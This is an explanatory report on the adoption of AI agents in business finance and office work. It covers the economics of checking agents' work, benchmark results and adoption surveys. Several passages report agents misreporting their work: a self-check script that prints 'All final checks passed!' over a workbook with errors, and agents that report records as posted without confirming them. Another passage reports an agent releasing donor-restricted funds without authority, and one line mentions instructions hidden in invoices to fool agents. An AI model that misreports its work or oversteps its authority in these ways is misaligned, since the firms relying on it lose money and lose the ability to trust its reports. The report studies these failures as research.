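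Visa and Mastercard have good reason to hurry, because they earn fees on card payments and an agent could just as easily choose a bank transfer. Their networks already connect the shops and banks that an agent needs to reach. But a token only handles the payment, so it doesn't help if a shop blocks the agent before checkout. Customers may hesitate too, since PYMNTS found that only 35% of consumers would let an agent use their saved payment details.

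The car plant is better placed than a consumer. Chris Ward of Truist told American Banker's conference that companies can already let software make payments directly through the treasury systems they use to manage their cash, within set limits and with a record of what it does. The plant's agent could prepare the $2,375 payment for the 380 hoses that arrived and pass it to the treasury system. That system would check the payment against the plant's limits and send it, so the agent would never need the finance manager's password. A small supplier without a treasury system would have to wait for its bank to offer something similar, or have a person approve each payment in the bank's app.

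## The cost of checking an agent's work

A person who approves an agent's payments in the bank's app has to decide how closely to check each one. EDI users rarely had to decide this for each message. They tested a new connection with a trading partner, and after that the software treated every order the same way. It rejected any message that lacked a required field, and someone looked into it. EDI could pass on a wrong number, such as a box of ten hoses counted as one hose, but it seldom made a new kind of mistake after testing.

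An agent can make a new mistake on any invoice, and the result may look like finished work. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a company requires its purchasing department to review invoices over $25,000, but the agent's written instructions still have an older, higher limit. The agent matches a $45,000 consulting invoice to an approved order and doesn't send it to purchasing. The supplier's record has a field showing that purchasing should review its invoices, but the instructions don't mention that field, so the agent ignores it. A clerk with the same instructions could make the same mistake, though a clerk might have heard about the new limit from a colleague.

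Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials in which an agent's tools either worked normally or failed in one of four ways. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference. The models were small or fairly old, so current ones may do better.

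### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an invoice takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that at the same accuracy, a task of 69 steps would fail more often than it succeeded. They treat this as a baseline, because in practice errors are often linked and often corrected.

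Errors tend to come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science, and found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For a given accuracy per step, clustering leaves more tasks without errors. In 1,000 ten-step tasks at 99% accuracy, about 100 steps are wrong. These errors spoil about 96 tasks if they are scattered at random, but only 20 if they come in runs of five within the same task.

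Agents also correct some of their errors. In the same study, they still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. If an agent recovered 30% of the 96 spoiled tasks, its success rate would rise from 90% to 93%. The programming agents recovered more often because their software gave them useful feedback. An agent should therefore be safer posting entries to an accounting system that rejects unbalanced ones than writing a report that nothing checks.

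Wang and colleagues looked at 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them the agents had already come across evidence against the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail, but the result suggests that many mistakes are detectable from information the agent already has.

Agents also fail more often on longer office tasks. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) tested agents on 420 tasks in seven business functions, including finance and procurement. The median pass rate was 83.8% on the simplest tasks (typically one action), 71.8% on tasks that need about three actions, and 56.6% on tasks that need about seven. If every action carried the same independent risk as a one-action task, the pass rate at seven actions would be 29%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that an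 agent can misunderstand a request only once, however many actions the task needs.

### When an agent pays for itself

For a firm, the accuracy of each step matters less than how often the finished work is wrong after checking, and what the error then costs. An agent is cheaper than a person if

*a* + *v* + *eL* < *h* + *gL*

Here *a* is the cost of running the agent on one task, *v* is the cost of checking its work, and *e* is the share of tasks with an error that the checks miss. *L* is the average loss from such an error. For a person doing the same task, *h* is the cost and *g* is the error rate. Rearranging gives the highest error rate the firm can accept from the agent:

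*e* < *g* + (*h* − *a* − *v*) ÷ *L*

Suppose the agent costs $0.30 a task and checking its work costs $1, while a clerk costs $6 and makes an uncaught error in 0.5% of tasks. The agent then saves $4.70 a task before any losses from errors. If an uncaught error costs $400, the agent is cheaper overall as long as it makes one in fewer than about 1.7% of tasks, which is more than three times the clerk's rate. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, the limit is about 0.52%, so the agent has to be almost as accurate as the clerk.

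For most invoices, the loss from an error is smaller than the amount billed. If the car plant pays for the 20 missing hoses, the supplier will probably credit the $125 once someone notices, so the plant loses mainly staff time. Many firms could therefore tolerate an agent that is somewhat less accurate than their clerks.

Payroll is riskier because one mistake can affect many people. An agent that misreads an overtime rule might underpay 500 employees in the same month. If each underpayment costs $40 to correct, the mistake costs $20,000. But one check can also cover all 500 payslips, so spending $200 on it adds 40 cents per payslip.

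With large payments, the error rate matters far more than the cost of checking. If an error costs $20,000, raising the checking cost from $1 to $20 lowers the tolerable error rate only from 0.52% to 0.43%. The extra $19 is worth spending if it prevents at least one more error per 1,000 payments. A firm should therefore keep a person handling its largest payments. It usually makes few of them, so it gives up little of the saving.

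Some work isn't worth checking. Suppose a $1 check cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 1%. If an error costs $400, the check prevents an average loss of $16 a task. If an error costs $20, the check prevents an average loss of only 80 cents, so the firm would do better to skip it.

### Checking as a bottleneck in software companies

Some of the best direct evidence that checking delays deployment comes from software engineering. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. It rates each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced use of AI that its staff described in production.

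| Level | Use of AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use their own tools | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents divide up work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had experiments that were more advanced than what they used in production. One, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a group of agents that assessed how severe malfunctions would be and drafted requirements from the results. The company couldn't rely on the agents for safety work, which required documented limits on their behaviour, because they behaved too inconsistently for the company to document such limits.

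Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute the delay to a "verification gap" with two causes. Agents often lack company knowledge that determines whether their work is right, and companies have no automatic way to confirm that the work does what they intended. Tests catch some faults, but a person has to judge the rest, and has more to judge as agents produce more. Two participants said that for some complex tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check the AI's version line by line, which means *v* was larger than *h* in the break-even condition.

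The study recruited a small sample through professional networks, so it can't show how common the problem is. Office work could be easier or harder to check than code. Programmers can run automated tests, which someone writing a management report can't, but an accounts department can compare an invoice with an order and a delivery record. Even so, checking doesn't have to cancel out the gains. One company's agents reviewed code within set limits and reportedly cut the time to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours.

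### Tests on accounting and office work

The most relevant accounting test is APEX-Accounting, which the AI data company Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. The July version had 160 tasks set in ten invented companies (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, *APEX-Accounting*, 2026). An agent gets a short request, such as reconciling two accounts at the end of the month, and has to find the right files itself. An AI judge marks the answer against criteria written by accountants.

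In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria, but no model met every criterion in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. On 58% of the tasks, no model met every criterion in any attempt.

Scores have since risen. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, scores too close to rank the models. But the test now has only 100 tasks, and that change could explain some of the rise. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

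These scores probably understate how well agents would do on an ordinary month-end close, because Mercor chose tasks that earlier models found hard. Mercor also sells training data to AI companies, so it has some interest in showing that models have more to learn. The break-even condition compares an agent with a person, so a firm would also need to know how often its own accountants make mistakes.

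The July tests also show that running an agent can cost far more than 30 cents. With a limit of $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25 and scored within four percentage points of Claude Fable 5.

The strongest models' failures were mostly in accounting judgement rather than in using the software. Among the low-scoring attempts that Benchek and colleagues classified, reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% for each of the top three models, and none came from misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, found a similar pattern. Misreading or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts by Claude and GPT agents, while errors in building or delivering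 the spreadsheet caused 13%. A spreadsheet that works properly is therefore weak evidence that its figures are right.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 24 tasks that included matching invoices to orders before posting them. The best two completed 22 tasks, while three completed none. On the 12 tasks that required changing a record, the researchers also made the system's reply unclear, so that the agent couldn't tell whether its change had gone through. In 235 of the 310 attempts where this happened, the agent didn't successfully check the record or retry the change. In an accounts department, such an agent might report an invoice as posted when it wasn't.

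Users can't be relied on to notice such problems. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of finance agents, an AI model playing the customer was satisfied in 35 of 150 sessions, but automatic checks found a serious fault in all 35. Some of the checks may have been too strict, since nearly every session failed two of them. Even without those two, only 2 of the 150 sessions would have passed. One report gave an investment strategy's largest loss as 18.96%, but its own data showed 21.91%, which exceeded the customer's 20% limit.

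### What software can check and what needs a person

Ordinary software can easily recalculate a loss from the data, and it does so the same way every time. Other checks depend on facts that aren't in the records or on judgements that no fixed rule can settle.

| Work | What software can check | What a person may need to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | Quantity and price match the order and delivery; the invoice isn't a duplicate | Whether a consultant did the work properly |
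| Payroll | Everyone paid is on the staff list; pay is close to last month's | Whether an unusual bonus is justified |
| Month-end close | Debits equal credits; the accounts match the bank statement | Which costs belong in which account; which errors are too small to matter |
| Large payments | Amount and bank details match the approved records | Whether a request to change the bank details is genuine |

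In the brake-hose example, a matching program can multiply the 380 hoses delivered by the agreed price of $6.25 and block any payment other than $2,375, no matter how the agent arrived at its figure. But the check relies on accurate records, so if the warehouse miscounted the hoses, the program will approve the wrong amount.

Software can also prevent some errors. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents often repeated an action because they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had worked. Attaching a unique reference to each action, so that the system could detect repeats, cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. A payment system that rejects repeated references would give a firm similar protection.

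Month-end work is harder to check this way. In one of Mercor's tasks, an agent correctly confirmed that a law firm's ledger and accounts agreed on a balance of zero. But $23,500 of lawyers' fees was missing from both because someone had recorded it as an ordinary expense, so comparing the totals could not have revealed the error. *FinBalance* (2026), another accounting test, fixes the accounting policy in advance so that each question has one right answer. It also leaves out the judgements a real accountant has to make about which errors are large enough to matter.

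If software clears most tasks, people have much less to check. Suppose automatic checks cost 2 cents a task and pass 90% of the agent's work, and checking each of the rest by hand costs $6. Checking then costs an average of 62 cents a task. If the automatic checks stop more good work by mistake and pass only 70%, the average rises to $1.82. False alarms can therefore use up much of the saving even when the agent is accurate.

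*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) compared fixed rules with AI agents at finding faults planted in the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. It priced a missed fault at the likely fine and a false alarm at 250 reais of an accountant's time. With clean scans, errors by a strong set of rules cost an average of 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the best agent. With poor scans, the gap was smaller, at 4,937 reais for the rules and 5,986 for the best agent.

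In a later round, adding an agent to the rules caught 9 more faults but raised 123 more false alarms. Having the AI model only transcribe the scanned pages and letting the rules look for faults worked better. But when a delivery stamp gave the month as a word, the rules missed all 15 faults that depended on it, while an agent found them all. Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory and have withdrawn some earlier claims, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

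Firms could also have a second AI model check the first. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this can create false confidence because both models may miss the same errors. If an agent gets 5% of its invoices wrong and the checker misses a fifth of those, 1% of all invoices remain wrong. That rises to 4% if the checker misreads the same unusual invoices as the agent and misses four-fifths of the errors. An agent's check of its own work deserves even less trust. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), an agent's own script printed "All final checks passed!" for a workbook that contained 14 Excel errors.

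AI checkers can still help, and training seems to matter more than size. Rahman and colleagues found that the best of six leading models located an agent's first mistake in less than a third of runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. When they used it to choose among several attempts at the same task, the success rate on a test of computer use rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

Before a firm relaxes its checks, it needs evidence that its agent's error rate is low enough. If it checks a random sample of about 180 invoices and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.7%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.52%, it would have to check about 570, also finding no errors. The wholesaler with 1,000 invoices a month could collect the larger sample in under three weeks. A supplier with 300 a year would need almost two years, and might have to start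 again if the agent's maker replaced the underlying model in the meantime. A software vendor could pool results from thousands of small customers, but those results would be less reliable for a firm with unusual invoices.

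## How far AI agents have spread by late 2026

Of the four measures applied to the older technologies, availability is the easiest to establish, because any firm with a payment card can now buy an AI agent. Official surveys give good figures for the share of firms that use AI, but most don't count agents separately. Private surveys do, and their results range from under 20% to 75%. Few firms publish how much work their agents finish correctly without help, so nobody can give a reliable national rate of unattended completion. The share of transactions that agents handle is almost as poorly known.

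### Official counts of AI use

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied.

The question can't show how many of these firms use agents. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the wording used until October, which listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI alongside machine learning and voice recognition. A firm would answer yes whether it had a simple chatbot on its website or agents that approve its invoices.

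Changes in the survey's wording also make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that said yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, probably mostly because of the broader question. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The national rate was 24.2% in the first survey with the new term and 25.0% in the second, so the change seems to have made little difference.

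Large firms are ahead in using AI, as they were with EDI, but by much less. Averaged over six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. For EDI in 2001, the figures were 95% and 5%. A small firm can try AI for the price of a monthly subscription, which probably narrows the gap. Use also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives rates in early May of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

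In the EU, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The rate was 37.8% in Finland, 8.4% in Poland and 8.5% in Bulgaria. Finland was also far ahead of the other two in e-invoicing, so some of the gap may reflect how digital each country's firms already were. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that Finland's rate rose by 17 percentage points in a single year, so the gap in percentage points is still widening unless the rates in Poland and Bulgaria are rising at least as fast.

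Of the AI uses listed in the European survey, the closest to agents is "automating workflows or assisting in decision making". In 2025, 29% of large Irish firms reported this use, according to Fox's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025*. The category includes both software that pays an invoice and software that only recommends paying it. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026, but its breakdown by type of AI has no category for agents.

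### Why one country can have several rates

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures could be right, because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers. If every one of these firms used AI and no smaller firm did, fewer than 1% of firms would have adopted it, but more than half of all workers would work at a firm that had.

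British surveys also disagree about how many businesses use AI. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) found that about 25% did in late December 2025, while the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found 41%. The second figure covers only businesses that handle digitised data, which were 86% of the total. If the other 14% used no AI, the rate for all businesses would be about 35%. The remaining difference could come from the question wording, the dates or the mix of firms that replied.

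Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and spending software, can see which of its customers pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the share at 55.9% in September, more than twice the Census Bureau's rate. But Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. Ramp's data also miss free tools and AI built into other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. The figure could therefore be too low for some kinds of use and too high for others.

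AI use can also be widespread but light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In Britain, the average number of AI tools per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years, according to TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*.

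The best official evidence on what AI does inside firms comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau asked last winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that sales and marketing was the most common use of AI, while sourcing (finding and buying supplies) was among the least common. Two-thirds of the firms using AI did so only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones.

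Between 18% and 23% of American firms counted as AI users, depending on whether the measure is business functions or workers' tasks. Only the remaining third of these users could have handed any task over completely, which puts a rough upper limit at 6% to 8% of all firms. Most firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. The limit is uncertain because only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, and it may be higher now because AI use has grown since.

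A European survey published in October points the same way. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized companies surveyed used AI or other software to help manage work, but only 2% fully automated decisions. The survey covered matters such as schedules and staffing, and a firm might well let an agent pay a $50 invoice before it let one make those decisions.

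### Surveys that ask about agents

Private surveys of agents differ even more than official surveys of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented one, run by the consultancy McKinsey. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* draws on the research company's own surveys and on interviews with people who build agents. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, reports a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents.

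| Survey by | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue over $1 billion | Scaling agents across the organisation | About 20% |
| CrewAI | 500 senior executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees | Using agents today | 65% |
| Forrester | Leaders at large companies | Adopting agentic AI | 75% |

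Much of the gap disappears when the samples and questions are more alike. Among McKinsey's respondents at organisations with revenue over $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function and another 33% were piloting or experimenting with them. The total of 73% using agents in some way is close to the results from CrewAI and Forrester. The surveys' results for large companies differ mainly because each counts a different level of use.

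Forrester, which applies the strictest test, found that only a small minority of companies had agents in "meaningful production", not counting chatbots that it calls "agentish". In McKinsey's survey, 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots across their organisations, more than twice the share scaling agents. The research firm Gartner estimated that 17% of organisations had deployed agents by the spring, according to Enterprise DNA, a website that collects AI statistics.

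CrewAI's results deserve more suspicion than the others. All 500 executives planned to expand their use of agents, and none reported zero benefit, which is hard to believe of any technology. The survey also found that 81% described adoption as fully scaled or expanding, but only 65% said they were using agents today, so at least 16% gave inconsistent answers. On average, executives estimated that they had automated 31% of their workflows with agents, but an executive at a company with 5,000 employees is unlikely to have counted the workflows.

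McKinsey isn't neutral either, because it sells advice about AI, but it publishes its definitions and survey dates, which makes its results easier to check. It defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. That is close to the definition used here, except that it doesn't exclude agents whose every action a person approves.

McKinsey's figures show that the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. McKinsey calculated both years on the same basis and says the two samples were similar enough to compare. The "about 20%" in the table comes from a different question, about scaling across the whole organisation, so comparing it with a 2025 figure for individual functions would understate growth.

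Enterprise DNA also cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG in which the share of organisations with employee adoption of agents rose from 23% to 56% between the first and second quarters of 2026. A third of large organisations could hardly have rolled out agents to their staff in three months, so the rise seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey or in what they understood by an agent.

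### Finance, purchasing and customer service

Far fewer companies use agents in any one department than use them somewhere in the business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, which includes searching a company's documents, and 10% in software engineering. The share was below 10% in finance, supply chain management and customer service operations. A year earlier, McKinsey (2025) found no function above 10%, so the highest share has barely risen.

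Software companies' records don't depend on what executives remember. Greenberg reports in *AI Agents Are Transforming Enterprise AI Adoption* that Databricks, a data software company, found a sharp increase in systems that combine several agents, based on usage at more than 20,000 organisations. According to Enterprise DNA, Salesforce's agent product, used largely for customer service and sales, had reached $1.2 billion in annualised revenue by spring 2026, roughly triple the figure a year earlier. These are good signs that customers are building and buying agents, but they don't measure how many customer queries or invoices the agents finished.

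Customer service comes closest to having published figures on how often AI agents finish tasks without human help. Intercom reported in late 2025 that Fin, its customer service agent, resolved about two-thirds of conversations on average. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in frustration can therefore count as a success, so the true rate may be lower.

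Quality can drop even when a reported automation rate is accurate. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people for customer service again.

Other companies publish an improvement without the starting point. According to a Google Cloud report summarised by Enterprise DNA, an agent at Australia's Macquarie Bank increased "self-service resolutions" by 38%. That could mean customers now resolve about 28 of every 100 queries without staff, up from 20, or 69, up from 50.

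There is even less evidence from finance. Freeport-McMoRan, for example, hasn't said how many of its sales invoices its agents finished without a person. TechInformed reports an analysis of AI users' messages in which financial and tax work was more common in finance and insurance than in other industries. This shows that people in finance ask AI for help with financial work, but their messages are a sign that they are still working on the tasks themselves.

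A useful rate would require knowing how many invoices arrived in a given month, how many of them an agent worked on, how many of those went to payment without a person, and how many later needed correcting. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices, and its agent works on 600 and finishes 420 alone, 10 of them incorrectly. The firm could advertise a completion rate of 70%, but its agent has correctly finished 41% of all its invoices. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable data on the tasks firms delegate to AI, its errors and how often people override it don't yet exist globally.

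### Why software development is further along

At technology companies, 31% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in software engineering, about three times the rate for all industries. The figure was 24% in 2025, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. Software engineering also accounted for about half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, far more than any other field, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

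Companies are also relying on what the agents produce. Nearly a third of the respondents told McKinsey their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This is stronger evidence of reliance than a subscription to an agent, because the company then has to depend on the software its agents wrote.

The 10% rate for software engineering across all industries understates its lead over other functions. McKinsey asked this question only of people whose organisations already used AI in the function, but calculated the rate as a share of all respondents. A hotel chain with no programming for an agent to do therefore lowers the rate. Nearly every organisation has invoices to pay, so a rate below 10% in finance leaves much more of the possible work without agents.

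Programmers had other advantages over accounts clerks besides automated tests and the ability to restore an earlier version. Their work was already on the computer as text. They could often try a new tool by themselves, while a clerk who wants an agent to post invoices needs access to the accounting system and permission from the finance department. AI companies had another reason to start with code, because their own programmers could test the product every day.

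### Ten million accounts for a personal agent

Personal agents have spread faster than any of the business technologies, at least by number of accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is roughly one in forty people there. British open banking took two years to reach its first million users.

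In September, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. As of 5 December, it is too soon to know how many people have used them for these tasks.

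The number of accounts does not measure how many tasks people delegate. Suppose 3 million of Muse's 10 million account holders each give it four tasks a month, and it finishes half of them without further help. It would then complete 6 million tasks a month on its own, or 0.6 per account. If only 500,000 people did the same, the total would be 1 million, but Meta could still report 10 million accounts. The monthly figures for British open banking are more useful because they include payments as well as connections.

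Some of the tasks people give Muse will fail however capable it is, such as shopping on Amazon, which began blocking it in September.

Employees could also start delegating work to personal agents without any decision by management. Last winter, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of American firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. An employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal agent may not tell anyone. The Census Bureau surveys only businesses with employees, so its adoption rate doesn't include a plumber who works alone and has Dots send invoices and chase late payers.

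## Will agents escape the old barriers? The arguments on each side

Any firm can buy an agent, yet in 2026 fewer than one in ten of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in finance. This may be because agents aren't good enough yet, in which case they could spread very quickly once they are. Or it may be because firms, banks and governments are slow to change however good the agents get, as they were with EDI.

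### The case for a fast spread

The optimistic argument comes mainly from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to develop into "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". Such an agent would join a company like a new remote employee, reading its documents, using its software and messaging colleagues. He thought it would need enough memory to absorb the background to a job, more time to think through problems, and full use of a computer.

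Aschenbrenner also argued that a drop-in worker would be much easier to adopt than earlier, weaker AI. A company has to rearrange its work to get much out of a chatbot, but it already knows how to give work to an employee. The economic value of AI could jump when drop-in workers arrive, because many firms would not have finished adapting to the earlier tools. His timeline had not changed by that September, when the abstract for his seminar, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would arrive by 2027.

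The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses similar reasoning to explain why AI has spread slowly so far. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he calls the usual explanation, that technology takes a long time to spread, "cope" for missing capabilities. He borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AI would fit in even more easily, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had learned. Companies could also avoid the risk of hiring a stranger by starting another copy of a proven agent.

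Put together, the argument is:

1. A capable agent can use the same software and documents as a human worker.
2. Firms absorb new workers within weeks, without redesigning themselves.
3. An agent can learn a firm's records faster than a recruit can, and the firm can copy an agent that works well.
4. Capable agents will therefore spread faster than earlier business software did.

Whether agents escape the old barriers depends a lot on how capable they are. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes the more than one hundred hours Patel spent trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten. A model could improve during a session if he corrected it, but it lost most of what it had learned when the session ended. His human editors kept getting better by noticing small things. He compared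 using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

Patel has since changed his mind about when AI will become capable enough, but apparently not about how fast it would then spread. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

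Patel's 2025 argument about AI companies' revenue is weaker than it looks. He reasoned that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models if they were as good as people, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and four orders of magnitude below $20 trillion is $2 billion. OpenAI alone took in several times that in 2025. A fully capable agent might also be very cheap. At the 30 cents a task used earlier, compared with $6 for a clerk, agents could do all the work for 5% of the wages, or $1 trillion a year. That is still far more than AI companies earned, so the gap is real but smaller than Patel suggests. Either weak models or slow adoption by firms could explain it.

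Slow adoption now is also compatible with Aschenbrenner's prediction. A firm that expects drop-in workers to be available in two years has a good reason not to spend $100,000 today connecting a weaker agent to its accounts.

### What a recruit has that an agent lacks

The claim that agents can use the same tools as people is mostly true inside a firm, which controls its own software and can give an agent a login, but it is less true outside. A new purchasing clerk at the car plant can order paper from Amazon and check a balance at the bank. An agent with the same passwords may be able to do both jobs well, but Amazon and several large banks have blocked agents, and some of the reasons they give would still apply even if agents made fewer mistakes.

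Firms absorb new workers quickly, but a recruit brings both skills and other things that firms, banks and courts have long known how to deal with.

| What a recruit brings | What an agent has | Would a more capable agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity: a bank can check who they are, and they can sign a contract | A login that belongs to a person or a firm | No, unless laws or banks' rules change |
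| Personal accountability: they can lose their job or be sued | A user and a maker who may answer for it | No, though fewer errors would make this matter less |
| Credentials: licences, degrees and references | Test results and perhaps a record at other firms | Partly; it could build a record, but licences generally go to people or firms |
| The ability to pick up unwritten rules | Written instructions and whatever it can find in the files | Yes; Patel thinks this is the main thing missing |

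An agent doesn't always need its own legal identity, because a supplier can usually hold the plant to what its agent writes. Identity matters more when a bank has to decide who is giving an instruction, or when a seller has never heard of the firm behind the agent.

The recruit is more accountable than the agent in some ways, but not in all. Fear of dismissal gives a clerk a reason to be careful, and an agent has no such fear. But an agent also has no personal debts or family ties to suppliers that might tempt it to steal. Many accounting controls, such as requiring one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, exist because employees sometimes steal. A firm might relax some of these controls for an agent, though it would need others against outsiders who hide instructions in an invoice. It also couldn't satisfy the two-person rule with two copies of the same agent, because whatever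 fools one is likely to fool the other.

Byrnes's immigrant analogy is weakest for jobs that require credentials. Even a skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before working independently. But only about a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and an accounts clerk rarely needs one, so this objection does not apply to most office tasks.

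The bigger problem with the analogy is that most recruits fill a vacancy. The firm has already decided what the job is, who will supervise it and how much the person can approve. Filling vacancies with agents would be fairly easy but slow. If the plant had 100 clerks, a fifth of the remaining clerks left each year, and agents replaced only those who left, about half the original clerks would still be there after three years. To go faster, the plant would have to dismiss people or change their jobs, which is harder than filling a vacancy.

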